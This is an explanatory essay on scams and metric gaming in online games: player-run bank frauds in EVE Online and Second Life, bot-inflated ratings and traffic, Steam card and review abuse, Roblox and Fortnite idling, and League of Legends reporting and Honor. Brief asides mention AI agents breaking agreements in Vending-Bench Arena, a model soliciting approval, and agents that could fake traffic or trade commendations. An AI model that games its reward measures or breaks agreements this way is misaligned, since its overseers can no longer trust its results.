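A player called Cally built up EVE Intergalactic Bank over four months in 2006, according to HEXUS. The bank took deposits and promised to invest them in other players' businesses. Laboratorium's *When Virtual Banks Fail* (2006) explains that the bank paid a few percent a month, which was low for an investment in EVE and so suggested low risk. Other players vouched for the bank, and its operators kept in regular contact with players outside the game.

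That August, Cally claimed on the official forums to have taken 790 billion ISK. At a press conference reported by Ten Ton Hammer, CCP said the true amount was lower but still significant, and would not give a figure. It isn't clear whether Cally had planned the theft from the start or gave in to temptation later.

CCP let Cally keep the money. CCP's *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* confirms that "scamming, confidence tricks and theft are permitted", except when the scammer pretends to be raising money for charity. CCP did forbid selling the proceeds for real money. Its staff were watching Cally's accounts for such sales, according to Husemann's *EVE Online Press conference notes* (2006), because 800 billion ISK might have been worth about $170,000.

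### EBANK, 2009

The next big bank, EBANK, was founded by Ricdic, an Australian technology worker with an excellent reputation. Engadget's *Establishing trust in EVE's player-run financial institutions* (2008) presented him as a visionary undaunted by the earlier scam. The Escapist's *EVE Online Banker Scams Over 80 Billion ISK* reported that when a manager at a smaller bank left with over 80 billion ISK, Ricdic offered EBANK's support to the victim.

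By June 2009 EBANK held 2.3 trillion ISK in deposits. Its chairman, who worked for one of the Big Four audit firms, described its controls in Infosecurity Magazine's *Online game EVE sees virtual EBank robbed by CEO*. Several people each held part of the money, and at least two directors had to approve a loan.

That month Ricdic took about 200 billion ISK, nearly 9% of the deposits. He told Reuters, in *Gamer steals from virtual world to pay real debts* (2009), that an advertisement for a black-market website gave him the idea, and that he needed money for a house deposit and his son's medical problems. He sold ISK for about $5,100. CCP banned him for the sale, and he could have kept playing if he had stolen the ISK without selling any.

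Ricdic's salary was small compared with what he stole, since EBANK later reported that it had spent 75 billion ISK on salaries for its whole staff, well under half of what he took. His salary might also have ended soon. LaVista Vista, a director, said in Engadget's *New perspective on EVE Online's latest bank embezzlement* (2009) that Ricdic was thinking of leaving the game, and the bank had already made tentative plans to transfer his job. But he left behind collateral that he could easily have taken, which suggests that he acted on impulse rather than planning the fraud for a long time.

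Customers withdrew about 600 billion ISK in the following weeks. LaVista Vista maintained that the bank had always been "extremely sound" and that its checks had kept the theft small. Less than two months later, EBANK froze every account. Svarthol (2009) reported in *EBANK Releases Financial Statements Revealing Depth of Crisis* that the bank had assets of 884 billion ISK and liabilities of more than 1.9 trillion. The bank put the deficit at 1.2 trillion, although these figures imply about 1 trillion.

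Ricdic's theft, which EBANK now put at 250 billion, accounted for only about a fifth of the stated deficit. EBANK lost another 275 billion when the borrower defaulted on a loan he had arranged. The bank hoped to resume normal service in about a year, but it was still losing roughly 12 billion a month, according to Engadget's *EVE Online's largest player-run bank freezes accounts due to massive deficit* (2009).

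### Phaser Inc., 2011

Phaser Inc. was clearly a deliberate fraud. One of its two founders said it was a Ponzi scheme "right from the start", paying early depositors out of later deposits. It promised 5% interest a week. At that rate, 1 billion ISK left in the scheme for a year would grow to 12.6 billion, and Phaser's debts would double about every 14 weeks even if nobody new joined.

Phaser closed in August 2011 after eight months. By then it had paid 345 billion ISK in interest, returned 453 billion in withdrawals and kept 1,034 billion, according to figures quoted by Kotaku Australia. These add up to the 1.8 trillion that the founders said they had collected. EVE Online's *Ponzi Scheme a Success* notes that some players doubted the profit, for which the founders had offered no proof.

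Phaser's founders built its reputation by paying interest with the depositors' own money. MetaFilter's *We don't have to worry about ISK for a very long time* (2011) quotes a letter in which they insisted that their customers' testimonials were genuine. The testimonials probably were, since Phaser had been paying people. After the founders automated the process, players sent them billions without any personal contact. Near the end, they advertised heavily to bring in as much as possible before they closed.

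In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *In-game Ponzi nets US$50K* (2011), the founders said they did it "because we could" and because the rules allowed it. They suspected that many customers had used the same password on Phaser's website as in EVE, but they didn't try to empty those accounts because that was against the rules. An instruction to make as much money as the rules allow would permit what they did. AI agents told to maximise profit in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, have also broken agreements. The founders had played EVE since 2004 under other names, so they kept their old reputations as well as the money.

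### Ginko Financial and the bank ban

Second Life is a virtual world whose residents make and sell most of its goods. Its operator, Linden Lab, lets them exchange its currency, the Linden dollar (L$), for US dollars, so a bank there could lose what was legally real money. Ginko Financial collected deposits through virtual cash machines. MediaVillage's *Second Life Bank Collapse* reports that it paid 0.19% a day in its first year and later 0.10%. With compounding, those rates come to 100% and 44% a year:

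1.0019³⁶⁵ ≈ 2.00 and 1.0010³⁶⁵ ≈ 1.44

In July 2007 Linden Lab banned gambling, and worried residents began to withdraw their money. Ginko claimed L$192 million in deposits, about $750,000, but kept only around 5% ready to pay out. On July 27 it briefly stopped withdrawals, then cut the daily limit from L$300,000 to L$5,000, about $19, as the lawyer Duranske (2007) reported in *Ginko Financial Suspends then Limits Withdrawals*. Many customers got nothing even at that limit.

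A rescue plan, in which Ginko would buy one of Second Life's stock exchanges with money raised by selling shares on that exchange, failed within days. In August Ginko turned its customers' accounts into bonds, which soon lost most of their value and ceased to exist in October. The losses may have reached $700,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Fleecing of the Avatars* (2007). One depositor lost $144 that she had earned partly by hosting a virtual game of Slingo, and another lost $460.

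Nobody has established whether Ginko's operator, who used the name Nicholas Portocarrero, meant to defraud anyone. He admitted that he and his staff were each taking $1,000 to $2,000 a month out of deposits, according to Duranske's *Ginko Wrapup* (2007). Deposits appeared to rise by L$2.1 million in three hours during the run. Duranske inferred on the blog Virtually Blind (2007) that Ginko had borrowed money and counted the loan as a deposit, and concluded that the bank was either fraudulent or negligently managed.

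A reader replied that a thief would have left with the money instead of borrowing more to pay customers. Duranske partly agreed, but pointed out that someone who had already spent the deposits would also have a reason to keep the bank open. The calculation above can't settle this, because D is only the money an operator can take. If Ginko had only its 5% reserve in cash, D was about $37,500, which is less than two years' income for someone drawing $2,000 a month. Even a dishonest operator might have made more by carrying on than by leaving.

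Ginko could have failed even with an honest operator. At the time of the run, it was adding about L$250,000 (roughly $1,000) in interest to its customers' accounts every day. Unless its investments earned that much, it could pay its old customers only with money from new ones.

Other banks in Second Life then defaulted too. In January 2008 Linden Lab announced that, from January 22, only those with a government registration or a banking charter could offer interest or a direct return on an investment through an object in Second Life, such as a cash machine. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Virtual Banks* (2008) quotes the company's complaint that these banks often promised returns of 20, 40 or even 60% a year. Under Linden Lab's *Policy regarding inworld banks*, offenders risk suspension, account closure and loss of their land.

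Linden Lab said it could not predict which banks would fail and could not become a banking regulator, according to The Escapist's *Linden Lab Moves to Restrict Banking in Second Life*. Under the ban it had to do neither, because staff only had to check whether a cash machine offered interest and whether its owner had a licence. However, the ban also forced honest banks without a licence to close.

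### Audits, shared control and blacklists

LaVista Vista both audited EBANK and helped run it as a director. On June 6, the day LaVista Vista learned of the theft, the bank's website carried a notice in LaVista Vista's name asking people to stop making deposits because of "technical problems". Engadget's *EVE Online's largest player-run bank rocked by embezzlement* (2009) quoted the notice four days later, when the news had come out. LaVista Vista said there really had been a technical problem, caused by removing Ricdic's access.

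Even an independent auditor needs genuine records. Some EVE scammers who promised to double people's money showed them web pages of past payments, supposedly copied from the game's own data. CCP Games' *Notice concerning scams citing the wallet API* explains that part of this data was invented. CCP banned the practice after victims contacted customer support, thinking the game was broken. An audit can expose a careless bank, but depositors must still trust the auditor and the records.

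Dividing the money among several people reduces how much any one of them can steal, and this probably limited Ricdic's theft. But it doesn't help if one person can persuade the others to give up their control. In 2010 an investment scheme called Titans4U split its valuable blueprints among a board of trustees. A player called Bad Bobby tricked the other trustees into releasing enough shares to give him a majority, and left with assets worth 850 billion ISK, according to Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2012).

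Blacklists are meant to penalise theft after it happens. EBANK threatened to name borrowers who would not repay, and one angry resident of Second Life began a list of people involved with Ginko. Being named can hurt people who want to keep doing business under the same name, but it would have done nothing to Phaser's founders, who had other accounts. Another resident pointed out that Ginko's operator could return the next month under an alternate account and start again, and argued that Linden Lab should check that each account belonged to a different person.

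### Collateral, trusted brokers and the game's own code

A lender who takes collateral worth more than the loan doesn't have to trust the borrower, but the borrower has to trust the lender to return the collateral. EBANK kept its borrowers' collateral in a corporation that Ricdic controlled. A later player bank, described in EVE Online's *The Bank Of Eve Opens In A Difficult Market*, also asked its customers for collateral. This protected the bank if borrowers defaulted, but depositors still had to trust the bank with their money.

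Traders could ask a neutral player to hold the payment until the goods had changed hands, an arrangement called escrow. The best known of these brokers was Chribba. EVE's largest warships were too big to dock at a station, so players had to exchange them in open space, where either side could cheat. Chribba held the buyer's money until the buyer was safely in the ship, and charged 300 to 500 million ISK, according to PC Gamer's *Meet the most honest man in EVE Online*.

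Chribba said in CCP Phantom's *Community Spotlight* (2012) that by June 2012 he had handled over 52 trillion ISK, including trades of 3,000 of these ships. That is around 17 billion ISK per ship, or 43 fees of 400 million each. The ships had existed for about seven years, so he averaged at least 36 trades a month. Stealing a typical payment would therefore have earned him little more than five weeks' fees and ended the business. He likewise said in MeinMMO's *We asked the most honest player of EVE Online* that honesty had earned him more than scamming ever could.

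Unlike a bank, Chribba held one customer's money for a short time and then passed it on. A broker's total income can keep growing while the amount at risk stays the same, so a long record is better evidence of safety for a broker than for a bank. But the most expensive ships cost about 100 billion ISK, or seven months' fees, and a broker about to leave the game would have had a good reason to steal one.

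An honest broker can still make mistakes. In one early trade that Chribba brokered, the sellers had drained the ship's energy so that it could not escape. The buyer disconnected, and Chribba assumed the deal was done and paid the sellers. Their friends then arrived to hold the ship to ransom.

In 2016 CCP added space stations big enough for these ships to dock in, so players could exchange them safely without a broker. Chribba said this ended the business "overnight". The change is the clearest case of a protection that removed the need for trust instead of moving it to someone else, although both players still depended on CCP's code.

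Code enforces only the terms the players agreed to. According to EVE University, a players' guide, the game's contracts are "rock solid", and scammers succeed by getting people to misread them. When a player hires someone to deliver cargo, the game can hold collateral from the carrier and give it to the customer if the cargo doesn't arrive. If the cargo is worth 50 million ISK and the collateral is 500 million, the customer can gain 450 million by destroying the carrier's ship on the way, even if the cargo is lost.

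Game code also enforces exchanges better than banking agreements. A game can swap a ship for money in a single step, but a bank takes deposits now and promises to repay more later, and someone must be free to invest the money in between. The game could remove most of the risk by holding collateral for the full value of every loan, but then players with nothing to pledge couldn't borrow.

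## Second Life, Steam, Roblox and Fortnite: rewards tied to ratings and popularity

Linden Lab, which runs Second Life, paid residents for being popular. It gave a weekly bonus to those whom others had rated highly, and it paid the owners of places that attracted many visitors. Residents soon learned to inflate both their ratings and their visitor counts. Valve later had similar trouble with trading cards and reviews on Steam, its PC games store. Roblox and Fortnite, where users build games for one another and earn money when people play them, had similar problems.

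### Second Life's ratings

In 2003 residents of Second Life received a weekly stipend that varied with their reputation, as Linden Lab's vice president Ondrejka (2004) described. Many relied on it, because Linden Lab taxed the land and objects they owned. Residents rated one another for behaviour, appearance and building. Until that August, Linden Lab divided a fixed pool of Linden dollars among the residents who qualified, using a weighted score:

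score = ¾ × total rating + ¼ × change in rating that week

Residents complained that their bonuses kept falling. The company's founder, under the in-world name Philip Linden (2003), announced in *Bonus stipend payments to be stabilized for better predictability* that the bonus pool would now depend on the number of residents. Only total ratings would count, so a rating would be worth as much in later weeks as in its first.

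According to Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008), residents paid once to give a rating, but the recipient earned income from it every week. Suppose a rating costs L$5 and raises the recipient's weekly bonus by L$1. If thirty people at a party all rate each other, each pays 29 × 5 = L$145 and then receives an extra L$29 a week, recovering the money in five weeks. The payback time is the same for any number of guests. If Linden Lab raised the fee to L$25, the guests would need 25 weeks to recover it, but they would still profit if the bonus lasted longer. Because all residents' bonuses came from one pool, much of the money would come from residents who weren't at the party.

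Residents did hold such parties, and a determined one could collect as many points as they wanted. Some volunteers who were supposed to help newcomers refused to do so until they got a positive rating, much as an AI model trained on users' approval might learn to solicit it. Gangs also organised raids to lower a victim's rating. In February 2005, Nekokami Dragonfly (2005) complained in *Rating system proposal* that some people had ratings for building without ever having made even a plywood box. Dragonfly proposed letting residents rate a skill only where they could see it, for example by clicking on an object to rate its maker. That would have made ratings more informative, but guests at a ratings party could still have made simple objects and rated one another for them.

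The same month, Robin Linden (2005), in *Discussion Transcript*, suggested eBay-style feedback points for events, possibly with a bonus. Residents immediately predicted that hosts would throw out guests who didn't rate them well, and that competitors would mark one another down. One resident suggested ignoring the highest and lowest scores, as in figure skating. That protects a host from a single hostile rater, but it doesn't help when the host chooses the whole audience.

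Linden Lab (2005) halved the rating bonus in January and also cut payments for events, which together saved about L$4.5 million a month. At the end of August it announced that it would halve the bonus again and then end it, saving another L$6.8 million a month, or roughly 19% of all its incentive payments. The remaining half of the bonus cost at most L$4.5 million a month in January, since cutting the other half saved no more than that. By August it cost at least 50% more. Halving the rate had clearly not contained the cost, although Second Life's growth probably explains much of the increase.

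Both times, Linden Lab gave inflation as the reason and did not mention cheating. In October Linden Lab (2005) also abolished negative ratings and deleted the existing ones, which ended the raids. Residents kept spending money to improve their own ratings even after the bonus had gone. Yet by early 2006, according to Engadget, few people who understood the system took much notice of anyone else's ratings. Linden Lab eventually removed ratings, saying this would reduce the load on its databases.

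### Paying for visitors

Linden Lab also wanted to reward people who built places worth visiting, and it used the time others spent there as a proxy. It called this measure "dwell" and later "traffic". According to Second Life Wiki's *About Traffic*, each resident originally had a fixed number of points a day, which the system divided among places in proportion to the time the resident spent in each. From 2006, a place earned one point for every minute an avatar (a resident's character) stayed there.

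Linden Lab gave an award in US dollars to the 2% of landowners with the most traffic. In August 2004, 36 landowners shared $2,308, or about $64 each. The company also paid popular places daily in Linden dollars. A high traffic score moved a place up the search results.

Owners began paying visitors to stay. A "camping chair" paid an avatar a small sum for sitting in it, and *Linden Lab expands Second Life traffic gaming policy* (Nino, 2009) lists variations in which avatars danced or appeared to wash windows. In the forum thread *LL to Dump Developers Incentives* (Lizbeth Marlowe, 2005), a club manager wrote that a Christmas ball with over 50 guests had earned just over 9,000 points in three hours. Under the 2006 formula, an avatar that never leaves earns 24 × 60 = 1,440 points a day, so seven idle avatars would earn more in a day than the ball did. The most popular place in Second Life had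 over 100,000 points, and the manager guessed that 70 to 80% of the avatars there had nobody at the keyboard.

The manager was a competitor, and the guess may be too high. But a large land dealer in the same thread had gone from three or four places on the list of popular places to none. One community had come second in the dollar awards without any camping chairs, so paying visitors wasn't the only way to succeed. Another owner was spending L$10 on traffic for every L$1 received in traffic payments, which makes sense only if a better position on the lists brings in customers.

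Linden Lab decided to phase out the dollar awards by the end of March 2006, and in April Philip Linden (2006) ended the daily payments too. The daily payments had cost L$4.7 million in March, about $16,000 at that quarter's average exchange rate. The stated reason was again the currency, which had lost 11% of its value since mid-February.

One resident had predicted that ending the dollar awards would hurt the wrong people. The awards covered 90 to 100% of some smaller venues' budgets but only a small part of the largest venues' budgets. The resident also expected camping chairs to survive, and they did, even after the daily payments ended. Owners still had a reason to buy traffic because it affected search results.

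### Bots as visitors

Owners then found a way to fill their chairs without paying anyone. In April 2008 an earlier instalment of Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008) described how an owner advertises generous rates, puts bots in all the chairs, and has the bots return the money. Real people come and wait for a free chair, which might add 50% to the traffic. Like the EVE players who bought implants from themselves, the owner appears to spend money that never leaves their control. On one energy company's island, about 60 bots posed as if in conversation or watched its promotional videos.

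Engadget estimated that Second Life had around 10,000 bots and campers. When the servers failed, people logged out or couldn't get back in, but the number online never fell below about 10,000. The estimate assumes that only about 500 of those still online were people actively using the world.

Other bots belonged to people who had no interest in the places they visited. Engadget's *Second Life traffic gaming* (2009) reports an interview with somebody who ran 70 bots and earned $100 to $200 a week from camping chairs, or between $1.40 and $2.90 per bot, for about five minutes' work. This person had given up making and selling furniture in Second Life because bots were more profitable, so a scheme meant to reward people for creating things had led at least one of them to stop. An AI agent told to raise a shop's traffic could succeed in the same way, without attracting any customers.

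One early fix made it harder to manipulate search results with fake accounts. In March 2008, Engadget's *No payment info, no search weight* reported that Second Life's new search system ignored the profiles of accounts with no payment details on file. Shop owners had been using bots to list their shops among the favourite places on those profiles, and this no longer improved their search ranking. But the traffic score still counted every avatar, including those whose owners had never paid.

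In April 2009 Linden Lab banned the use of bots to raise traffic. Engadget (2009) considered bots a good target because groups of them are easy to spot. Twelve days after the rule took effect, Engadget's *Linden Lab's new traffic bot policy, one week on* (2009) revisited 23 known bot sites and found the bots still there, although the total number of users online suggested that about 2,500 bots had gone offline elsewhere. In May, Linden Lab extended the ban to camping chairs.

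In June the person with 70 bots had received no warning and planned to stay until forced out. Some competitors had already left, which freed up chairs, and every extra minute brought in money. A well-known fashion designer, however, received a warning for a "Lucky Chair" that gave a prize to visitors whose names began with the letter it displayed.

By September the ban seemed to be working. Engadget's *Second Life median concurrency declines as bots/campers progressively purged* (2009) put the number of bots at over 15,000, after a sharp fall in the median number of users online. Engadget also noticed that the minimum number online had stayed at around 40,000, but couldn't explain why. Bots that run day and night are online even at the quietest hour, so removing thousands of them should have lowered the minimum too. Many bots probably did leave, but the estimate of 15,000 is unreliable.

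Varvello and Voelker (2010) measured bots in *Second Life* more directly, though only in one popular region and before the ban. They followed 3,291 avatars for ten days in 2008 and suspected 4 to 7% of being bots. The avatars that met the most others were online about 90% of the time, so bots would have made up a larger share of activity than of accounts, as in RuneScape. Linden Lab disconnected avatars that hadn't moved for 15 minutes, and the bots avoided this by taking short walks.

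On January 20, 2010, Linden Lab stopped counting accounts towards traffic if their owners had declared them to be bots, according to Engadget's *Second Life scripted agents to be exempted from traffic this month* (2010). Declaring a bot was voluntary then. Linden Lab's *Scripted Agent Policy* now requires it for accounts that mainly run as bots, and still forbids using bots to raise traffic. Excluding declared bots helps a shop owner whose bot greets customers, because the bot can't inflate the shop's traffic by accident. It doesn't stop cheats, who won't declare their bots, and Linden Lab depends heavily on residents to report undeclared ones.

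### Steam's trading cards

Valve added trading cards to Steam in 2013. People receive cards for playing a game and can swap or sell them. As GameSpot's *Valve Is Changing Steam Trading Cards To Combat "Fake Games," Here's How* explains, some developers began releasing games only for the cards. Any developer could generate free keys, which are codes that unlock a copy of a game. These developers generated thousands of keys, gave them to bots that ran the game to collect its cards, and then sold the cards. The bots also made the game look popular, so Steam's algorithm might recommend it to real customers.

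Valve considered restricting keys but decided against it, because honest developers needed them and it doubted that a restriction would work. According to its statement in MCV's *Steam clamps down on fake game trading card scammers*, cheats would only have to find another way to get the game into their bots' accounts for less than the cards brought in.

In May 2017 Valve began withholding a game's cards until a "confidence metric" indicated that real people were buying and playing it. GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam cracks down on trading card abuse to combat fake games* adds that people who had played before that point would then receive their cards. Players of a successful honest game therefore only had to wait, while a fake developer had to pay for enough convincing players before earning anything.

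How well this works depends on what the crowd costs. Suppose that a fake game's bots could collect $1,500 worth of cards, that the game sells for $1, and that Valve releases the cards after a certain number of purchases. Valve usually keeps 30% of a sale. A developer who buys their own game gets the other 70 cents back, so each fake purchase costs only 30 cents:

| Purchases required | Cost of faking them | Profit from $1,500 of cards |
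|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $300 | $1,200 |
| 5,000 | $1,500 | $0 |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | −$1,500 |

Valve would have to require more than 5,000 purchases to make this fake game unprofitable, and many legitimate games never sell that many copies. That is a good reason to use several kinds of data, as Valve does, and to keep the details secret. Digital Trends notes that Valve had already tried the metric on Greenlight, its earlier system for choosing new games, where it worked less well because fewer people took part.

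Some users worried that small, legitimate games would never qualify. Valve replied that the change would affect only a limited number of games, according to PC Gamer's *Steam trading cards are getting an update to prevent abuse*. According to its documentation, Valve rechecks games several times a day, and failing the test doesn't make a game less visible in the store. A wrong decision therefore does limited damage, and a later check can correct it.

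The following year Valve reported that makers of fake games had moved on to exploiting other parts of Steam. KitGuru's *Valve is introducing more restrictions in an effort to combat 'fake games'* reports that games that hadn't passed the test could now offer at most 100 achievements, the badges players earn for completing tasks, and that these no longer counted towards a player's total. This move is fairly good evidence that cards had stopped paying, since the makers would have had little reason to change a method that still worked. But Valve published no count of fake games from before or after the change.

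### Steam's reviews

Steam shows the percentage of a game's reviews that are positive, and a good score helps to sell the game. Developers could give free keys to friends or to paid reviewers in return for praise. In September 2016 Valve stopped counting reviews from people who had activated a game with a key towards its score, though it still displayed them. Valve had found at least 160 games where key users left a substantially higher share of positive reviews than people who had bought the game on Steam.

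A gap like that can have an innocent explanation, because people who seek out a key may already be fans. Supporters who had paid for a game through Kickstarter usually received keys, so the rule stopped their reviews from counting towards the score even though they had spent money on the game. The rule also made praise more expensive to buy but still possible. A dishonest developer could reimburse a reviewer who bought the game on Steam. At $10 a copy, the developer would lose the $3 that Valve kept, whereas a key had cost nothing.

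In 2020 Valve began letting Steam users spend points on awards for reviews they liked, and the reviewer received some of the points. This gave people a new reason to write unhelpful reviews. They posted jokes and pictures of cats made out of text, often with a request for awards. These reviews didn't necessarily mislead anyone about the game, but they took space from useful ones. In 2024 Valve kept the reward but changed its ranking so that jokes and text pictures would appear lower down, where fewer people would see them and give them awards.

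### Roblox and Fortnite

Roblox used to pay creators partly according to how much time its Premium subscribers spent in their games. This encouraged idle games, in which a character gains points or levels just by standing there. Sellers also offered visits and likes from bots, which could make a game look popular enough for real users to try it.

In July 2025 Roblox began paying creators 5 Robux, the platform's currency, when an "active spender" plays their game for at least ten minutes, provided it is one of the first three games that user plays that day. An active spender has spent at least $9.99 on Roblox in the previous 60 days. Ten hours of play earns the creator no more than ten minutes, so creators have much less reason than before to keep players idling.

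The rule also makes bots expensive. A bot that visits three of its owner's games every day earns the owner 15 Robux a day, or 900 in 60 days. At the rate Roblox offered creators in late 2025, that was worth about $3.40, roughly a third of the $9.99 the bot had to spend to qualify. The owner could recover some of that $9.99 by having the bot buy things in those games, but Roblox takes a share of each purchase and pays creators much less for a Robux than it charges users.

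Since 2023, Epic Games, the developer of Fortnite, has put 40% of the game's net revenue into a pool for the creators of its maps, or "islands", and divided it largely according to how much people play them. Islands can also award players experience points that unlock rewards elsewhere in Fortnite, and on some islands players could earn these points by leaving a character in the right spot overnight. This increased both the creator's playing time and the player's level, so neither had a reason to report the other. Epic has responded by limiting the experience points islands can give. In January 2026 it also began letting creators sell items inside their islands, which gives them income that idle characters don't provide.

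### Comparing the repairs

Ending a payment for high numbers stops people from faking them only if the numbers have no other use. In Second Life, ratings still brought prestige after the bonus ended, and traffic still brought customers. Delaying the payment harms honest creators less than ending it, but it deters cheats only if they can't produce the required evidence cheaply. Requiring expensive evidence deals with that problem but excludes people who can't afford it.

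| Repair | What still rewarded faking | Honest people who lost out |
|---|---|---|
| Second Life ended its rating bonus | Prestige | Residents who had earned their ratings |
| Second Life ended its traffic payments | A higher place in search results | Small venues that relied on them |
| Steam delayed trading cards | Achievements, until Valve limited them | Players of small games that never qualified |
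| Steam stopped counting reviews from key users | A better score, at the price of refunding buyers | Kickstarter supporters |
| Roblox paid for visits by active spenders | The same payment, at a higher cost per bot | Creators whose players don't spend |

How well a measure resists cheating depends on how much money the cheat can't get back. Owners who filled camping chairs with their own bots paid almost nothing, however high the advertised rate, and a developer who buys their own game on Steam loses only Valve's commission. Roblox's test is stronger because most of the money doesn't return to the person who runs the bot. But creators now also have a reason to design for users who spend money, since a child who plays a game every day and never spends anything adds nothing to its daily reward.

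## League of Legends, Overwatch and Counter-Strike: commendations and reports from other players

Players of team games rate people they have just played with, so they know more about what they are rating than Second Life residents, who could rate builders whose work they had never seen. But they have also just won or lost together, and may commend someone for winning the match or report someone for losing it.

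In Riot Games' League of Legends, two teams of five play a match of about half an hour, usually with strangers. Afterwards, each player can report any of the others once, in a category such as verbal abuse or "intentional feeding" (dying on purpose, which strengthens the enemy). Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015) collected 10.9 million of these reports on 1.46 million players in North America, Western Europe and South Korea for *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*.

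Most reports came from the accused player's own team, usually after a loss. Riot tries to give both teams an even chance, but players reported for feeding or helping the enemy had won fewer than 15% of the matches they were reported for. This is partly because feeding the enemy makes a team more likely to lose, but some teams may also have blamed their weakest player. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, point out that players could report someone as an "unskilled player", but knew Riot never punished this and so might choose a punishable offence instead.

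Opponents reported more than teammates did in only one category, offensive names, which bother both teams equally. They seldom reported behaviour that was helping them win, but the odds that they would report feeding or helping the enemy were about 16 times higher when the word "report" appeared in the chat that both teams could read. Kwak and colleagues conclude that a direct request overcomes people's reluctance to get involved. Players may also ask mainly when the behaviour is blatant, which would explain part of the difference. To the extent that requests do work, they would also work against an innocent teammate.

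### The Tribunal

From May 2011, Riot used volunteer jurors, all experienced players, to check these accusations. Once a player had collected hundreds of reports over dozens of matches, Riot chose up to five of the reported matches at random, removed the names, and showed jurors the chat, scores and reports. The jurors voted to punish or pardon the player, and the majority decided. Punishments ranged from a short suspension to a permanent ban.

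Jurors, who had no stake in the match, pardoned 19% of the accused in North America, 15% in South Korea and 14% in Western Europe. In total they pardoned almost 237,000 people, all of whom had been through the first stage. Jurors were less likely to pardon players whose team had lost. Kwak and colleagues had expected the opposite, on the theory that sore losers make weak accusations. The result counts against the idea that reports from losing teams are mostly scapegoating, although the jurors could see who had lost and may have had the same bias.

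In 2013 Jeffrey Lin, who led Riot's work on player behaviour, said that the Tribunal and Riot's staff agreed in about 80% of cases, according to Cummings (2013), in *GDC*. Jurors punished about 84% of the accused, and Lin said the staff were stricter. If he meant that the staff punished more often, and if they checked a typical sample, a juror who punished everybody without reading anything would have agreed with them more than 84% of the time, which is more often than the Tribunal did.

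Jurors had some reason to vote "punish" whatever the case. Riot at first paid them in game currency, worth about two cents, for each vote that matched the majority. It later dropped the payment but still gave each juror an accuracy score and a ranking, both based on agreement with the majority. Jurors evidently cared about their records, since making the records public doubled participation, according to Dot Esports. In Western Europe, a juror who always voted to punish would have been "accurate" 86% of the time. Riot limited the number of cases a juror could judge in a day, set a minimum time for each, and let jurors skip hard ones. These rules slowed careless jurors, but "punish" was still the safest guess.

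Many jurors did look at the evidence, though. Blackburn and Kwak trained a program to predict verdicts, and it scored a randomly chosen punished case higher than a randomly chosen pardoned one about 80% of the time. The most useful clue was the emotional tone of what the accused had written, followed by the number of teammates who had reported them for verbal abuse. Jurors could see that number, so a group that filed many reports might have influenced the verdict as well as brought the case.

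*Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014) draws on interviews with 37 players and over 1,200 cases that one of the researchers judged in the game's Tribunal, where players served as jurors. Riot deliberately kept its rules vague so it could learn from the verdicts what players considered acceptable, and players worked out the details themselves. One analysed many cases and found that jurors punished 62% of the accused who had never written "noob" and about 85% of those who had written it at least nine times. Another was abusive only before and after matches, because Tribunal cases did not include that part of the chat, but a Riot employee noticed and upheld the ban.

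### Why Riot replaced the jurors

In spring 2014 Riot put the Tribunal into what it called maintenance mode and handed its work to software. Kou and Gui's *When Code Governs Community* quotes Riot as saying it did this for speed. Players had waited two weeks to a month to learn why they were in trouble, but the new system could restrict or ban them within hours. Riot trained the software on old verdicts, reports and commendations, much as AI developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer.

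Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* reports Riot's evidence that fast, specific feedback improves players' behaviour. When Riot told banned players only what kind of offence they had committed, 50% did not offend again in the next three months. When it sent a "reform card" with the chat and the jurors' judgement, 70% did not. When players received automated feedback within five to ten minutes, 92% did not.

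These comparisons are weaker than they look. Riot sent reform cards to all banned players, so it compared people banned at different times instead of randomly chosen groups. The Tribunal also handled players with hundreds of reports, while fast software can catch somebody after one bad evening. Riot had found that 87% of abuse came from usually neutral or positive players having a bad day, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Homophobia, sexism, racism reduced to 2 percent of League of Legends matches*. Many of these players would have behaved better next time even without a punishment.

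Riot's best-designed experiment tested messages rather than punishments. Riot showed players 24 messages in three colours and at different times, making 216 combinations, and compared these players with a control group that saw none. A red warning that teammates perform worse if you harass them reduced offensive language by 11% and verbal abuse by 6.2%, but abuse increased when Riot asked in red who would be the most sportsmanlike. Riot published only a few of the results, and with 216 combinations, about 11 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

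Riot achieved a larger effect with a simpler change: it switched off chat between opposing teams unless players chose to turn it on. Negative chat fell by 32.7%, according to Game Rant's *Has Riot Games Successfully Reformed 'League of Legends' Trolls?*. The share of matches with chat stayed about the same. The change didn't rely on players rating each other, so there was no score to manipulate.

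Players disliked losing the Tribunal. Of the 159 forum threads Kou and Gui examined from the automated period, 117 asked for human jurors to return. The researchers had searched for the word "Tribunal", so they were unlikely to find players who were happy without it. Players complained that the software didn't account for context, and that anyone who kept quiet could ruin matches indefinitely. The second complaint was largely right. Years later, Riot Games wrote in a */dev* post about its behaviour systems that it detected deliberate sabotage with around 70% accuracy. The company called that unacceptable and set a minimum of 95%.

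### Honor

In October 2012 Riot added Honor, which let players commend one another for being helpful or friendly, for teamwork, or for being an honourable opponent. Each player had a limited number of commendations to give, and those who received the most earned a visible crest. Just over a week later, reports of verbal abuse had fallen by 41% in normal matches and 17% in ranked ones, according to a Riot statement in Surrender at 20's *Initial Honor Results* (2012). Riot had no control group, and players might have filed fewer reports even if the abuse had continued, because they had something new to click on after a match.

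Riot expected players to trade Honor, so it made commendations from frequent partners count for less. It caught one player whose commendations had all come from the same friend, and another whom people had reported in every match but honoured in nearly all of them. Riot reset traders' Honor to zero. But strangers could still trade. In the comments under the announcement, players were already advising one another to announce at the end of a match whom they had just honoured, because that person would often honour them back. Honor from strangers counted the most, so this was an efficient way to collect it. An AI agent told to maximise its Honor could do the same in every match.

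GamesIndustry.biz's *Riot's recipe for "sportsmanship" in League of Legends* reports that by 2016 a review inside Riot had concluded that Honor, the game's commendation system, was "effectively doing nothing" to prevent abuse. Players gave Honor about once a month. Riot then began showing everybody a voting screen after each match, where they could honour one teammate for staying cool, leadership or being good company. Riot's Kimberly Voll said that players now used their vote about 60% of the time and that skill was a very poor predictor of who received Honor.

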